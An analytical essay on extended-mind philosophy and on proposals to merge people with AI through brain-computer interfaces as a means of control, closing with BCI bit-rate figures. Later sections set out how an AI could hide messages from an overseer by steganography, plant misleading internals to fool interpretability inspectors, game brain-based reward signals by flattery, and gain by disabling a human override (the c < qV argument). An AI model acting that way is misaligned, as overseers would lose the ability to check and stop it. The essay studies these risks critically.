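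Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", some feature of a process itself that makes it thinking, and they propose two. The first is that thinking involves content that doesn't derive from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, and the ink in Otto's notebook gets its meaning the same way, but a thought about a tree needs no agreement to be about a tree. The second is that thinking follows its own causal principles, such as the laws psychologists have found for how people form and recall memories, which don't apply to a notebook. Adams and Aizawa claim the evidence indicates that thinking doesn't happen outside a brain, though they don't claim that it never could.

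In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answered that much of the quarrel came from "crossed wires". Chalmers responds to the charge of fallacy in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*. He says that he and Clark appealed to parity, arguing that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does what memory does, not because Otto is attached to it. As for content, he thinks that what is stored in a brain may also get its meaning from elsewhere, namely from its relations to conscious states. He also thinks it would be chauvinistic to demand that all thinking follow the laws of human psychology.

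The reply rules out the rock, which contains no information and guides nobody to a museum, but it doesn't settle how similar two roles must be. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory do the same job in the loose sense that both store an address and produce it on request. They differ a good deal in detail, since memories fade, blend with each other, and sometimes come to mind unprompted. Clark and Chalmers call such differences shallow. Adams and Aizawa think these differences are exactly what psychology studies, though they concede that psychologists have no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

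Adams and Aizawa noted that brains can process language and recognise faces in varied conditions, and that phones and computers couldn't. Phones now do both. Their argument was about how the processing works, so a phone that recognises a face by a different method doesn't refute it, but they can no longer cite the missing abilities as evidence that the processing differs.

Chalmers takes another objection more seriously, that a mind consists of whatever happens between perception and action. Otto has to look at his notebook, so on this view the notebook is outside his mind, like anything else he sees. Chalmers contrasts him with Diva, a character of Clark's. Slight brain damage leaves Diva unable to do division, and an external silicon circuit connected directly to her brain restores the ability. Adams and Aizawa accept that the circuit is part of Diva's thinking. A device wired into the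 brain can therefore count as part of a mind even for people who deny that Otto's notebook is part of his.

Chalmers places brain-computer interfaces closer to Diva than to Otto. That might encourage supporters of implants, but today's devices are not very close to Diva. A Neuralink user can move a cursor without moving his body, but he still has to watch it on a screen. An implant that also wrote the result into his brain would be closer.

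In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher (Zed Adams, not Fred) reject the charge of fallacy but think it raises a good question. They answer that thinking spreads across a person and a thing only if the whole system takes responsibility for what it means. Otto at least crosses out an entry in his notebook when he finds that the museum is somewhere else. With a more capable machine, it is much less clear who would correct the error.

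### A notebook, a phone and an AI agent

Otto's notebook meets all four conditions because Clark and Chalmers designed the example that way. A phone is harder to judge because it is a collection of things that people trust to different degrees. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail several of the conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That now describes many people. Chalmers reports that his colleague Ned Block likes to say the thesis was false when Clark and Chalmers wrote it but has since become true because of smartphones.

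A phone that its owner keeps within reach even in bed is constantly available, and she can look something up in seconds. Her trust in what she finds varies. She dials her sister's number from the contact list without a second thought, but she may doubt what she reads on a website. The contact list passes every test, since she also typed in the number herself. The map application fails the test of past acceptance because she has never accepted, or even seen, most of what is in it.

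If we drop that test, as Clark and Chalmers half suggest, a driver who always follows her phone's map comes close to having beliefs about every street in the country. Chalmers calls this problem "cognitive bloat". He would tighten the conditions to reduce it and accept what is left as a surprising truth. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe the more ordinary view that a calculator doesn't improve anyone's mathematical abilities, because it relieves people of the need to use them. The same seems true of the driver, who gets to the right house but would be lost without her phone.

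The man with ALS who hands tasks to Grok through his implant might well have the agent available all day. But the agent is less stable than a notebook, because a company can replace the model behind it overnight, so that the same request leads to different behaviour. He can easily get an answer by asking silently and reading it on a screen, but to follow how the agent reached it, he has to read through a long series of steps.

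The trust condition conflicts with supervising an AI agent. In the later version that Adams and Aizawa reproduce, Clark requires that information from the resource "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", unlike the opinions of other people. If the man checks each of Grok's steps before it goes ahead, he is treating it as he would a new assistant, and by this test it isn't part of his mind. If he stops checking, Grok can count as part of his mind, but he no longer knows what it is doing on his behalf.

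A defender of Clark could answer that trust without checking isn't always careless. People trust their eyesight this way because it has served them well, and they might come to trust an agent for the same reason. They might, but Otto's trust is safe partly because his notebook contains only what he put there, while an agent produces new material every time. An agent is also most useful for work that its user can't do himself, which is the work he is least able to check.

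The past-acceptance condition is almost bound to fail, since people use agents to get results they haven't already worked out. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the word "midtended" for this kind of creation, which lies between work that a person steers from within and work that outside processes extend. When Brad Smith sent a reply that Grok had suggested, he chose the sentence but didn't compose it, and it might have been just what he would have said.

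Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI agent acts, and none of the conditions covers this difference. Otto read the address in his notebook and walked to 53rd Street himself, but an agent can buy the ticket for its user. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can hold some of a person's beliefs, and mention a secretary, an accountant and a waiter who knows what his regular customer likes to eat. These people are the closest thing in their paper to an AI agent. But a client doesn't control his accountant merely because she holds his beliefs about his taxes. She can still make mistakes with his money, or steal it. Whether the things an agent does are its user's own actions is a separate question.

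### Danaher's cyborg utopia

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, has a different reason for recommending that people become cyborgs, or at least for taking the idea seriously. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that people should be glad to lose most paid work to machines. But he worries that machines will also take over the activities through which people achieve things that matter, such as curing diseases or working out what justice requires, so that people receive the benefits without having brought them about.

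One response is a "cyborg utopia", in which people upgrade themselves to stay useful. Humans came to dominate the planet by outthinking other species, and the upgrade would let them keep that position. Danaher sees considerable merit in this idea because it would protect the agency people already value, rather than asking them to give it up for an unfamiliar kind of happiness. It would also make possible projects that unaided humans cannot manage, such as exploring space, the purpose for which Clynes and Kline proposed the cyborg.

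Danaher's doubts are mostly about what such a society would be like. People might escape none of the drudgery of work, and might also need surgery for implants to keep up with their colleagues. They would depend on the technology and on whoever supplied it. If they merged closely with each other, as the Borg do, there might be no individuals left whose agency was worth protecting. The technology is also a long way off. Danaher ends up preferring a "virtual utopia", in which people leave the practical problems to machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits whose goals they choose. That is fairly close to life in Banks's Culture, and people would give up control over most things of consequence.

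Clark's broad notion of a cyborg, which requires no surgery, does not always provide the benefits Danaher wants from merging people with machines. Danaher cares about the connection between what a person does and the good that results. Suppose that a mathematician's AI agent proves a theorem while she is asleep, and she wakes up, trusts the proof without reading it and publishes. There is hardly any such connection here, even if we count the agent as part of her mind and its achievement as hers.

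### When the machine is part of the self

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies his view to generative AI. He argues that building "hybrid thinking systems" is part of human nature, and that this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. His argument weakens the complaint that using AI is unnatural, but it doesn't help us tell which hybrids are safe, since people have also formed lasting attachments to harmful things such as tobacco.

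Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further in *AI as Part of Self*, arguing that constraining AI from outside will not achieve safety and alignment, because AI is no longer outside us. Recommendation systems and chatbots already influence what people notice and which options they consider, before any conscious thought begins. A supervisor whose attention an AI has shaped cannot check that AI independently. They therefore propose aligning the person and the AI together through "cognitive co-regulation", in which each constrains the other.

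Their point about supervisors is good. Their case for giving up on external constraint because of it is weaker, since an outside limit on a program, such as a spending cap, works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Gutoreva and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework directly, and that claims they developed mainly for chatbots may not hold for agents that work over long periods. The second limitation is awkward because elsewhere they use agents as their main reason for thinking that ordinary supervision breaks down.

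Their practical recommendations are sensible and rather familiar. AI systems should justify their answers, show their sources, indicate how uncertain the answers are, and prompt people to check them when the stakes are high. These measures encourage people to stop automatically accepting the machine's answers, which by Clark and Chalmers's conditions would make the machine less a part of the self.

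Even if the machine were part of the person, controlling it would be a kind of self-control, and people are not reliably good at that. They eat what they had resolved not to eat, and philosophers since Aristotle have discussed how anyone can act against her own better judgement. Similarly, a person might resolve every morning to check her agent's work and stop doing so by lunchtime. Gutoreva and colleagues call handing over judgement to a machine without reflection "cognitive surrender".

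*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* provides some evidence of this. It describes a randomised experiment in which students wrote essays with help from either ChatGPT or a human expert. The essays were about equally good, but the students with ChatGPT did markedly less to monitor and regulate their own thinking. The article also cites other research in which AI modestly improved students' thinking, so surrender isn't inevitable. Requiring students to question and revise what the AI gives them seems to help.

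People also need to know which tasks to delegate. Gutoreva and colleagues distinguish delegating too often or too rarely from delegating the wrong things. Suppose a doctor has a hundred cases, and an AI system would do better than she would on forty of them. She hands over forty, but only twenty are the right ones, so she has delegated twenty cases she should have kept and kept twenty she should have delegated. An inspector who looked only at her overall rate of delegation would find nothing wrong.

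A man who breaks a resolution usually knows he has, so he can try to correct himself. But Otto wouldn't know if someone changed 53rd Street to 51st in his notebook. He would set off for 51st Street with complete confidence, and as long as he consulted only the notebook, he would find nothing wrong. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of a tampered notebook and leave open whether Otto would believe the new entry, but he would act on it either way. He could protect himself by asking a friend to check the notebook once a month, but she could help only if she had some other way of knowing where the museum is.

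## How is merging supposed to keep people in control of machines?

The argument for merging grew out of a more modest hope for computers. In 1960, the year Clynes and Kline introduced the cyborg, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work. Licklider wanted better screens and controls rather than surgery. He accepted that machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, so he recommended the partnership for the years before that happened.

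Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought in 1993 that those years were running out. He expected superhuman intelligence within about three decades, but he pointed out that it could consist of people whose intelligence computers had amplified, rather than a separate machine. He thought this might be the easier route. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who had electrodes implanted in a nerve in his arm in 2002, argued that people should upgrade themselves rather than fall behind.

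In 2017, the year after he founded Neuralink, Elon Musk told a summit in Dubai that biological and digital intelligence would probably merge more closely. He thought this depended mostly on how fast information can travel between a brain and a computer, especially out of the brain. According to Kommersant's *Киборги уже существуют*, which collects his statements in Russian, he added that a fast enough link might solve the "control problem" of how people can keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. The blogger Tim Urban explained Musk's thinking, also in 2017, in a post of about 37,000 words.

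Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also argued for merging in a 2017 essay called "The Merge". As Torres (2026) recounts in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he thought people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main one.) He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will end up in conflict, so they would be better off on one team. His idea of merging was very broad and included becoming close friends with a chatbot.

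Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's call for a public "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and lasting devices for manipulating the brain from inside the skull. Koch hoped that future implants would let people learn skills and facts without trying.

Academic support for merging is weaker than it first appears. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide range of tasks. They listed merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses, along with regulation and several ways of restraining an AGI. But when they compared ways of enhancing people, they preferred uploading, or transferring a mind entirely to a computer, because they thought the biological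 part of a half-merged brain would hold back the rest.

In 2026, Musk and Altman were still promoting the technology, but they said less about merging as a means of control in their newest statements. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) describes remarks, widely shared on social media that June, in which Musk reportedly promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities". This promise leaves open whether people will be able to stop a machine. In January, OpenAI had invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that Altman co-founded, and in May he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people". In August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he told an interviewer that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future", meaning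 that society, rather than a few companies, should steer AI.

### The argument in steps

The advocates do not set out their reasoning as a proof, but it can be put together from what they say:

1. AI systems will become more capable than unaided people at nearly everything, including the work of supervising AI systems.
2. Nobody will prevent this.
3. People cannot for long direct, correct or stop machines that are much more capable than they are, unless the machines happen to want what people want.
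4. People who join themselves closely enough to the machines will not have this disadvantage.
5. The technology for joining them will arrive in time.

Conclusion: people who want to stay in control of the machines should merge with them.

Most of the difficulty is in premise 4, which leaves out how joining a machine would remove the disadvantage. Premises 2 and 5 are also open to doubt, and Altman himself now gives a reason to doubt premise 2.

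In 2017 he thought superhuman AI was inevitable unless humanity destroyed itself first. On 30 November 2026 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

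The new proposal gives human enhancement a different purpose. People in the original argument improve themselves to catch up with machines that nobody is holding back. In the new proposal, laboratories hold the machines back, and human improvement is one of the things that would allow further development. If the limits worked, merging would no longer be a last resort.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can be used to rank models, but setting a limit relative to people would also require some measure of human performance.

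On premise 5, Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison that it is much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to upgrade a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy. In the same way, engineers may find it easier to build an AGI from scratch than to upgrade a human mind. Sotala and Yampolskiy counter that someone who knows nothing about architecture can still get a sturdy house by copying an existing one. This is a fair defense of uploading, which copies a brain. It helps merging less, because an implant that makes someone more intelligent has to change how a working brain operates.

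The word "people" in the conclusion is also ambiguous, since it could mean everyone or only those who merge. Torres is sure that only those who merge would keep control, and argues that the rich men who recommend merging would never let the masses join them. This is partly a guess about their motives, but the worry doesn't depend on it. If merging works but is expensive, the argument shows at most how some people could keep control of the machines, and everyone else would then have to worry about those people.

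### Parity, bandwidth and identity

Premise 4 has at least three versions, and they require different technologies.

In the parity version of the argument, people must become as able as the machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the aim as "a level playing field", where gains in the machines' abilities would not matter if people could improve themselves to the same level. Koch and Warwick have the same aim. Parity doesn't require anyone to join the machine that needs controlling. A surgeon could enhance the AI's supervisors and leave the AI physically separate from them.

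Matching the machines in intelligence would not be enough for people to control them, just as neither of two equally strong chess players controls the other. It would give people a much better chance of understanding the machines and noticing when something was wrong, but people would still need some way to make the machines obey.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav points out that the researchers who make AI more capable are as likely to get implants as those who try to make it safe. If both groups work twice as fast, dangerous AI arrives sooner, and safety research is no further along when it does. Niplav suggests that a company could supply its implants only to people working on safety, or that implants could make people wiser as well as cleverer, so that more of them saw a reason to be careful. A company that needed customers would find it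 hard to keep up such a restriction. Nobody knows how to build implants that make people wiser, though Sotala and Yampolskiy mention proposals to combine cognitive enhancement with "moral enhancement", the use of technology to give people better motives.

Musk's version of the argument is about bandwidth. A person thinks much faster than she types, so a machine that works at electronic speed spends most of its time waiting for her input. If she could send her thoughts directly, she could give more instructions and correct mistakes sooner.

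This is plausible, but niplav replies that a faster link gives people an advantage only "by a constant factor". Suppose a supervisor can check 10 of a machine's plans an hour at a keyboard and 100 through an implant. If the machine's output of plans doubles every year, the implant's tenfold advantage will be gone in about three years and four months (log₂10 years). The machine may not improve that steadily, and three years could be valuable if somebody used them to solve the underlying problem. The implant would not solve it, because a faster link would not stop Grok from ordering a meal that its user cannot swallow.

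The identity version makes the boldest claim, that if the AI were part of the person, its aims would be her aims and there would be no second party to control. A new graduate who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Strad puts this more plainly than the famous advocates, arguing that because the AI was part of us, its motives would be tied to ours more strongly than if we had programmed them in. Altman's hope for a single team is similar. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Peter Turney's proposal to link an AGI directly to a human brain so that the two become one entity.

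Musk's picture of the mind seems to offer some support. *Merging with AI*, a page on Muskwiki, an anonymous wiki about his ideas, reports that he called people's phones and computers a "tertiary compute layer" in a 2024 interview. The two layers underneath are the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and drives, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. The cortex is more intelligent, yet much of its effort goes into satisfying the limbic system's drives. Perhaps an even more intelligent artificial layer would serve both.

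Niplav objects to this comparison. A person joined to an unaligned AI would share her mind with a more intelligent agent that had different goals, and the limbic system is not best understood as that kind of agent relative to the cortex. The limbic system and the cortex also evolved together in the same body and have never been able to survive without each other, a history that an AI trained separately for other purposes would not share with a person.

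Even if an AI became part of a person, it might not serve her. A tumour is made of a person's own cells, and it can kill her. An advocate of merging still has to explain what would make the AI's aims agree with the person's, which is the alignment problem again. Their aims could also come to agree because the person changed rather than the AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Warwick for the possibility that merged people would adopt "cyborg values" different from ordinary human ones.

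### What would the human part do?

Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI, divided the possible uses of brain-computer interfaces for AI safety into enhancement, merging and alignment aid. Enhancement corresponds to the parity version, and merging to the bandwidth and identity versions. Alignment aid uses recordings of people's brains to help train an AI that remains separate from them.

The general arguments about merging leave out what the person does once she is inside the system. Niplav considered the possible jobs one at a time, which is a better test because an arrangement that sounds reassuring in general can fail at the particular task the person is there to do.

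She might supply the values. The AI would show her a set of possible outcomes, and the implant would record how desirable she found each one. The AI would then look for the actions most likely to bring about the outcome she rated highest. She would need no technical knowledge, and she could rate far more outcomes than she could describe in words.

But brains do not seem to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. Suppose she gives a high rating to a town where the hospital has no waiting list, because she wants sick people to get treatment. The AI could empty the waiting list by making it so hard to join that nobody tries. The implant would have recorded her reaction correctly, and the AI would have given her the outcome she liked. If engineers could find the part of the brain that holds a person's final values, they could connect the AI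 to that instead, but niplav doubts that such a part exists.

A less ambitious way to supply values is to state them. Erler and Müller describe proposals for a "moral AI advisor" that would start from the values a person professes and work out what they imply in a given situation. It would also monitor her body and mental state, and could warn her that she was too tired to judge well. She would still decide what to do. The advisor might help her control her own conduct, but it wouldn't give her control over a machine that acts by itself.

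Her job might instead be to approve plans. Some researchers have proposed "approval-directed" AI systems, which do whatever their overseer would approve of rather than pursuing a goal by any available means. With an implant, the overseer could follow the machine's reasoning as it happened and withhold her approval as soon as she saw something she didn't like.

She can only approve of what she sees, though. Niplav hopes that an overseer with an implant could catch attempts at steganography, which means hiding one message inside another that looks innocent. But a machine good at this would produce reasoning that looked fine however fast she read it. Even an honest machine may come to think in concepts for which people have no words, and she would then need a translation. If the machine itself provides it, she is approving a plan based on a summary by the machine she is supposed to be checking.

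A more unusual proposal is for engineers to remove the part of an AI system most likely to go wrong and have a person with an implant do its work. Long-term planning is an obvious candidate, because an AI that plans only a few minutes ahead is unlikely to try to seize power. With a person setting the system's ten-year goals, the AI would only have to handle the next ten minutes.

This assumes that the AI system has a planning part which engineers can remove, but a neural network trained as a whole may plan in many places at once, or only as a by-product of something else. The person would also depend on the machine's short-term work for nearly everything she knew. If the machine chose which suppliers to ring, which reports to pass on and which problems to mention, it could narrow her options without making any long-term plans.

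Niplav suggests a variation in which the AI has no model of how people behave, and asks the person whenever it needs to predict someone's reaction. This would make it harder for the AI to manipulate people. But if the AI could learn from the person's answers, then after enough questions it would have the model that its designers had tried to keep from it.

She could also have the power to override the AI, which would run by itself but let her cancel its actions or replace them with her own choices. This is probably what many people mean by being in control. She would have the least to do this way, since she would only have to step in when something went wrong.

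An override also gives a machine with different aims a reason to get rid of it. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the general argument, which comes from Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom: certain kinds of behaviour, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, help with almost any goal, so a capable machine will tend towards them whatever its goal is. Let V be the value, by the machine's own measure, of finishing its plan, and suppose for simplicity that an interrupted plan is worth nothing to it. Let q be the probability that the person would interrupt, and c the cost to the machine of disabling her override. If it leaves the override alone, it can expect (1 − q)V. If it disables the override, it gets V − c. It therefore does better by disabling the override whenever

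c < qV

A better implant makes this worse in one respect, because the faster and more reliably the person can interrupt the machine, the larger q becomes and the more the machine gains by stopping her. Designers would have to make the override harder to disable at least as quickly as they made it more effective.

The calculation applies only to a machine that tries to maximise something and doesn't already aim at what the person wants. Niplav assumes maximisers because the mathematics of other kinds of AI is not yet satisfactory, and an agent like Grok, which runs errands on a computer, may not be one. But niplav's conclusion is hard to avoid in the case that frightens people, where the machine's aims conflict with the person's and it therefore has a reason to remove her from the system. If their aims don't conflict, there is much less need for the merger.

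Finally, she might help to inspect the machine. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from the enormous quantities of numbers inside it. Someone who could take in more of these numbers at once, and query them as fast as she could think, might notice patterns that a researcher at a screen would miss.

A machine that understood both its inspector and her instruments could exploit this. Niplav imagines an AI that alters its own internals so that the instruments show something moving, such as signs that it suffers from being locked up. The inspector thinks she has discovered a secret, but the machine planted it. Niplav acknowledges that this could also happen to an inspector using an ordinary monitor. It therefore doesn't count against implants in particular, but seeing more of the machine doesn't protect an inspector if the machine controls what she sees.

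### Has anyone said what merging is?

A person at a keyboard could do all these jobs, but more slowly. She could click on outcomes to rate them, read plans before approving them, write the ten-year strategy, press a stop button and study the network's internals. Niplav concludes that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction between people and computers, and that interfaces by themselves "offer no qualitatively new strategies" for alignment.

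In 2021, niplav knew of no public explanation of what it would mean to merge with an AI system, and found it worrying that Musk had built a company on a vision "that has no clearly articulated path to success". Although niplav acknowledges being neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, they had searched the internet and asked on two forums. Urban's post was the most thorough case available, but niplav could not tell from it whether merging meant that person and machine would each contribute to the other's thinking, or only that people would get cleverer. The philosophers Erler and Müller found Musk's plan unclear too. His reasons for it were familiar to them, but the details were "much less clear".

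Much of the writing since then is no more definite. In *The Merge*, Vance, a biographer of Musk, defines the term as the moment when human and artificial intelligence "become one". He presents Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, as having AI fused into his brain. But Arbaugh's implant, like Paul's in London, reads brain signals to move a cursor, which Arbaugh uses to play chess. Merge Labs describes its purpose as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability" (quoted in Padmanabhan, 2026, *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*), which is a goal rather than a description of the finished system.

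Sixteen researchers and specialists who met for two hours in January 2023 gave a slightly better answer. Their summary, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, includes a category called "cyborgism", meaning technology that enhances human abilities, for example by interleaving a person's thinking with an AI's. The summary's example is fairly specific, with engineers training a model to turn brain activity into behaviour, much as present models turn text into behaviour, and then steering it with recordings of people thinking about good things. The hope is that brain activity conveys complicated values more precisely than words do. But once engineers have the recordings, they no longer need the people, so nobody remains in the system to control it. By Long's division, this is closer to alignment aid than to merging.

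Bashkansky (2026) gives the most detailed picture in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. She resigned from OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a company that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. She imagines a morning at work in 2027, when she puts a band around her head and looks over what an AI agent did overnight. A label on a graph confuses her and a paragraph annoys her. Every ten seconds a model converts these vague reactions into written requests and sends them to the agent, which assigns each one to a subordinate agent. She predicts that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to take in the encoded thoughts directly. She expects AI to feel like "a natural, joyful extension of you".

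This answers several of the questions niplav could not get answered. Information leaves the head through the band and comes back through the eyes. The machine determines what counts as a request. The person has switched on automatic sending, so the request goes ahead if she does nothing.

These are odd choices for keeping control. While making coffee, she has a passing thought about what she wants to tell a job candidate at lunch the next day. The agent treats this as a prompt, decides that one of her graphs should be updated before she shows it to anyone, and assigns the work to another agent. She may well be pleased, but she gave no instruction. BNCI Horizon 2020's strict definition of a brain-computer interface requires the user to choose to perform a mental task each time, so this wouldn't count as one. An employee who did the same would be showing initiative, and his employer would find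 out afterwards what he had done.

Bashkansky is describing a convenient way to work and doesn't claim that it would keep superintelligence in check. Her description shows that someone can specify the bandwidth version in detail, and that a detailed design can make the connection closer while reducing how many decisions the person makes deliberately. An advocate who wanted the same device for control would at least have to add a way to tell a passing thought from a command, and say whose decision stands when the person and the agent disagree.

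The identity version is still much vaguer. Strad, who finds comfort in it, admits that it is unclear what merging would mean, and asks whether a person connected to a superintelligence could follow its reasoning. Turney proposes melding an AGI with a brain, and Altman describes a single team, but these only name the result. None of the three explains how the machine's aims would become the person's.

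### Brain recordings without a merger

Alignment aid avoids many of these problems because it needs only a device that reads. The AI stays outside the person. She contributes while engineers are training it, so she doesn't have to be connected to it, or even awake, when it acts.

An AI system normally learns about people from what they produce, such as text, pictures and ratings, which leaves out most of what they were thinking. If volunteers used a brain-computer interface while they read, argued and made choices, engineers would have a record of some of the thinking as well as its results. They could train a model to imitate both, in the hope that it would reach its answers in a more human way. They could also use the recordings to learn more about a person's reaction than a "yes" or "no" conveys, since someone may approve of an answer while finding it slightly distasteful.

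The participants in the 2023 workshop distinguished two such uses. The first is to extract human knowledge and values. Engineers could label recordings with the values at work at the time and train a model to recognise them, or have a program search a very large collection of recordings for unlabelled patterns. The second is to turn brain activity into a reward signal, the score that an AI system learns to increase during training. The system would try out a hypothetical action, and the reaction in people's brains would serve as the score. One suggestion was to measure well-being this way across much of humanity.

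In either case, engineers would have to find out what the signals mean. To learn which pattern of activity indicates disgust, for example, they would have to show people disgusting things, ask how they felt, and match the recordings to the answers. The decoder would then depend on the same self-reports it was meant to improve on. It might still be worth having, because it could pick up reactions too quick or too mixed for people to report, but a questionnaire with a scale from one to ten would be much cheaper.

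Using brain reactions as a reward signal has a worse problem, because an AI system trained to produce a certain reaction learns to do so by whatever means work. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the extreme case of a machine built to satisfy human preferences that changes people's brains to make their preferences as easy as possible to satisfy. This is less likely with a device that only reads brain activity during training than with a permanent implant that can also alter brain activity, but a system could still produce the reaction by flattering people.

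Better information about human values also doesn't make a machine share them. As Sotala and Yampolskiy observe, people can understand each other's values perfectly well and still disagree. Con artists, for example, are usually good judges of what their victims want. Recordings could help keep machines from misunderstanding people, but that part of the alignment problem may be shrinking anyway as AI systems get better at interpreting ordinary language.

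The workshop's participants ranked their ideas by how feasible they were, how long they would take and how much they would help. The approaches they thought most useful were generally the least feasible and the slowest, which is a problem if AGI arrives first. Cyborgism was an exception, because they expected it to be difficult and slow but didn't think it would help much even if it succeeded. This is a weak result, since each small group ranked only one of these qualities and had no experiments to go on, but it is one of the few times specialists have compared merging with the alternatives.

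Niplav also compared brain-computer interfaces with interpretability research, which needs no surgery and can begin at once. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav raised their estimate of the interfaces' value for alignment by perhaps half, but still preferred to put the effort into interpretability.

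## How much can pass between a brain and a computer today?

Musk claims that people need a faster link to their machines. Engineers can measure the speed of such a link by its information rate, which is the number of bits it conveys per second after allowing for errors. One bit is enough to identify which of two equally likely answers is correct, and ten bits are enough for 1,024.

### Counting bits

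Suppose a person chooses symbols from a grid on a screen using only her brain signals. The grid has N symbols, and the decoder picks the one she meant with probability P. The standard formula for the number of bits in each selection, B, is

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is what a selection would convey if the decoder never made a mistake. The other two terms are negative and subtract what the mistakes cost. For 32 symbols and a decoder that is right 95% of the time,

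B = 5 − 0.07 − 0.46 ≈ 4.5 bits

so two selections a second give about 9 bits a second. Being wrong one time in twenty costs more than a tenth of the information, because nothing marks which selections are the wrong ones. A decoder that chose at random would be right one time in 32, and the formula would then give zero.

The formula assumes that she is equally likely to want any symbol and that every wrong symbol is an equally likely mistake. The rate also depends on how quickly the system lets her choose, which can matter more than how well it reads her brain. In *World’s fastest brain-computer interface*, a study that used scalp electrodes, people chose among 32 targets, and each choice took 1.5 seconds, including a pause. A choice among 32 targets carries at most five bits, so no decoder could have given them more than 200 bits a minute of control. The program extracted an average of 701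 bits a minute from the recordings, but the participants could use only 183 for control. The best participant's recordings yielded 898 more bits a minute than the worst participant's, but improved control by only 47 bits a minute. Shorter trials would have raised the 200-bit limit, but the researchers thought anything under a second would be too fast for people to use.

This is a reason to be careful with companies' figures. Paradromics, an American implant maker, claims more than 200 bits a second for its device, about five times its figure for transcribed speech. The company took these measurements before its clinical trial began, when no participant had yet used the device to say anything, so they describe what the hardware can carry.

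### What people have done with implants

If Neuralink's numbers are right, some people can now move a cursor with an implant as well as able-bodied people can with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays an update from the company, reports that able-bodied mouse users reach 8 to 10 bits a second and that several participants have exceeded that range. One of them, Nick, passed 10 bits a second in his first week and has used his cursor to feed himself with a robotic arm.

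Mouse scores vary a lot from test to test, though. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed only about 5 to 6 bits a second with a mouse, and less than half a bit a second with Brainfingers, a device worn on the head. The fairest comparison would test the same person with an implant and a mouse, but most people who have implants can't use a mouse.

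Neuralink's speech decoder, like Casey Harrell's, turns brain signals into phonemes, the units of sound that make up words, and then into words. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) explains that the user has to make a deliberate effort, such as trying to say the words, and that the implant doesn't pick up stray thoughts or memories. In 2025, researchers decoded inner speech in real time, but the accuracy was unstable.

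On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced preliminary results from its speech trial. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that one participant with ALS produced 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with an error rate of 5.8%. The participant reached this speed in the first week of use. But *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* notes that this is an early result from one person, and El Español reports that the prototype still has no scientific or regulatory certification.

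To convert words into bits, assume that a word takes six characters, counting the space after it, and that each character of English carries about one bit. One bit seems too low for an alphabet of 26 letters, but English is very predictable, and a reader who has seen "elephan" hardly needs the "t". Then

75 words × 6 characters × 1 bit ÷ 60 seconds = 7.5 bits a second

without subtracting anything for the wrong words. The answer depends heavily on the second assumption. If all 125,000 words were equally likely, the selection formula would give nearly 20 bits a second for the same performance. But nobody is as likely to say "zygote" as "the". A decoder's language model already makes use of this, so the lower figure is a better estimate of what the person contributes.

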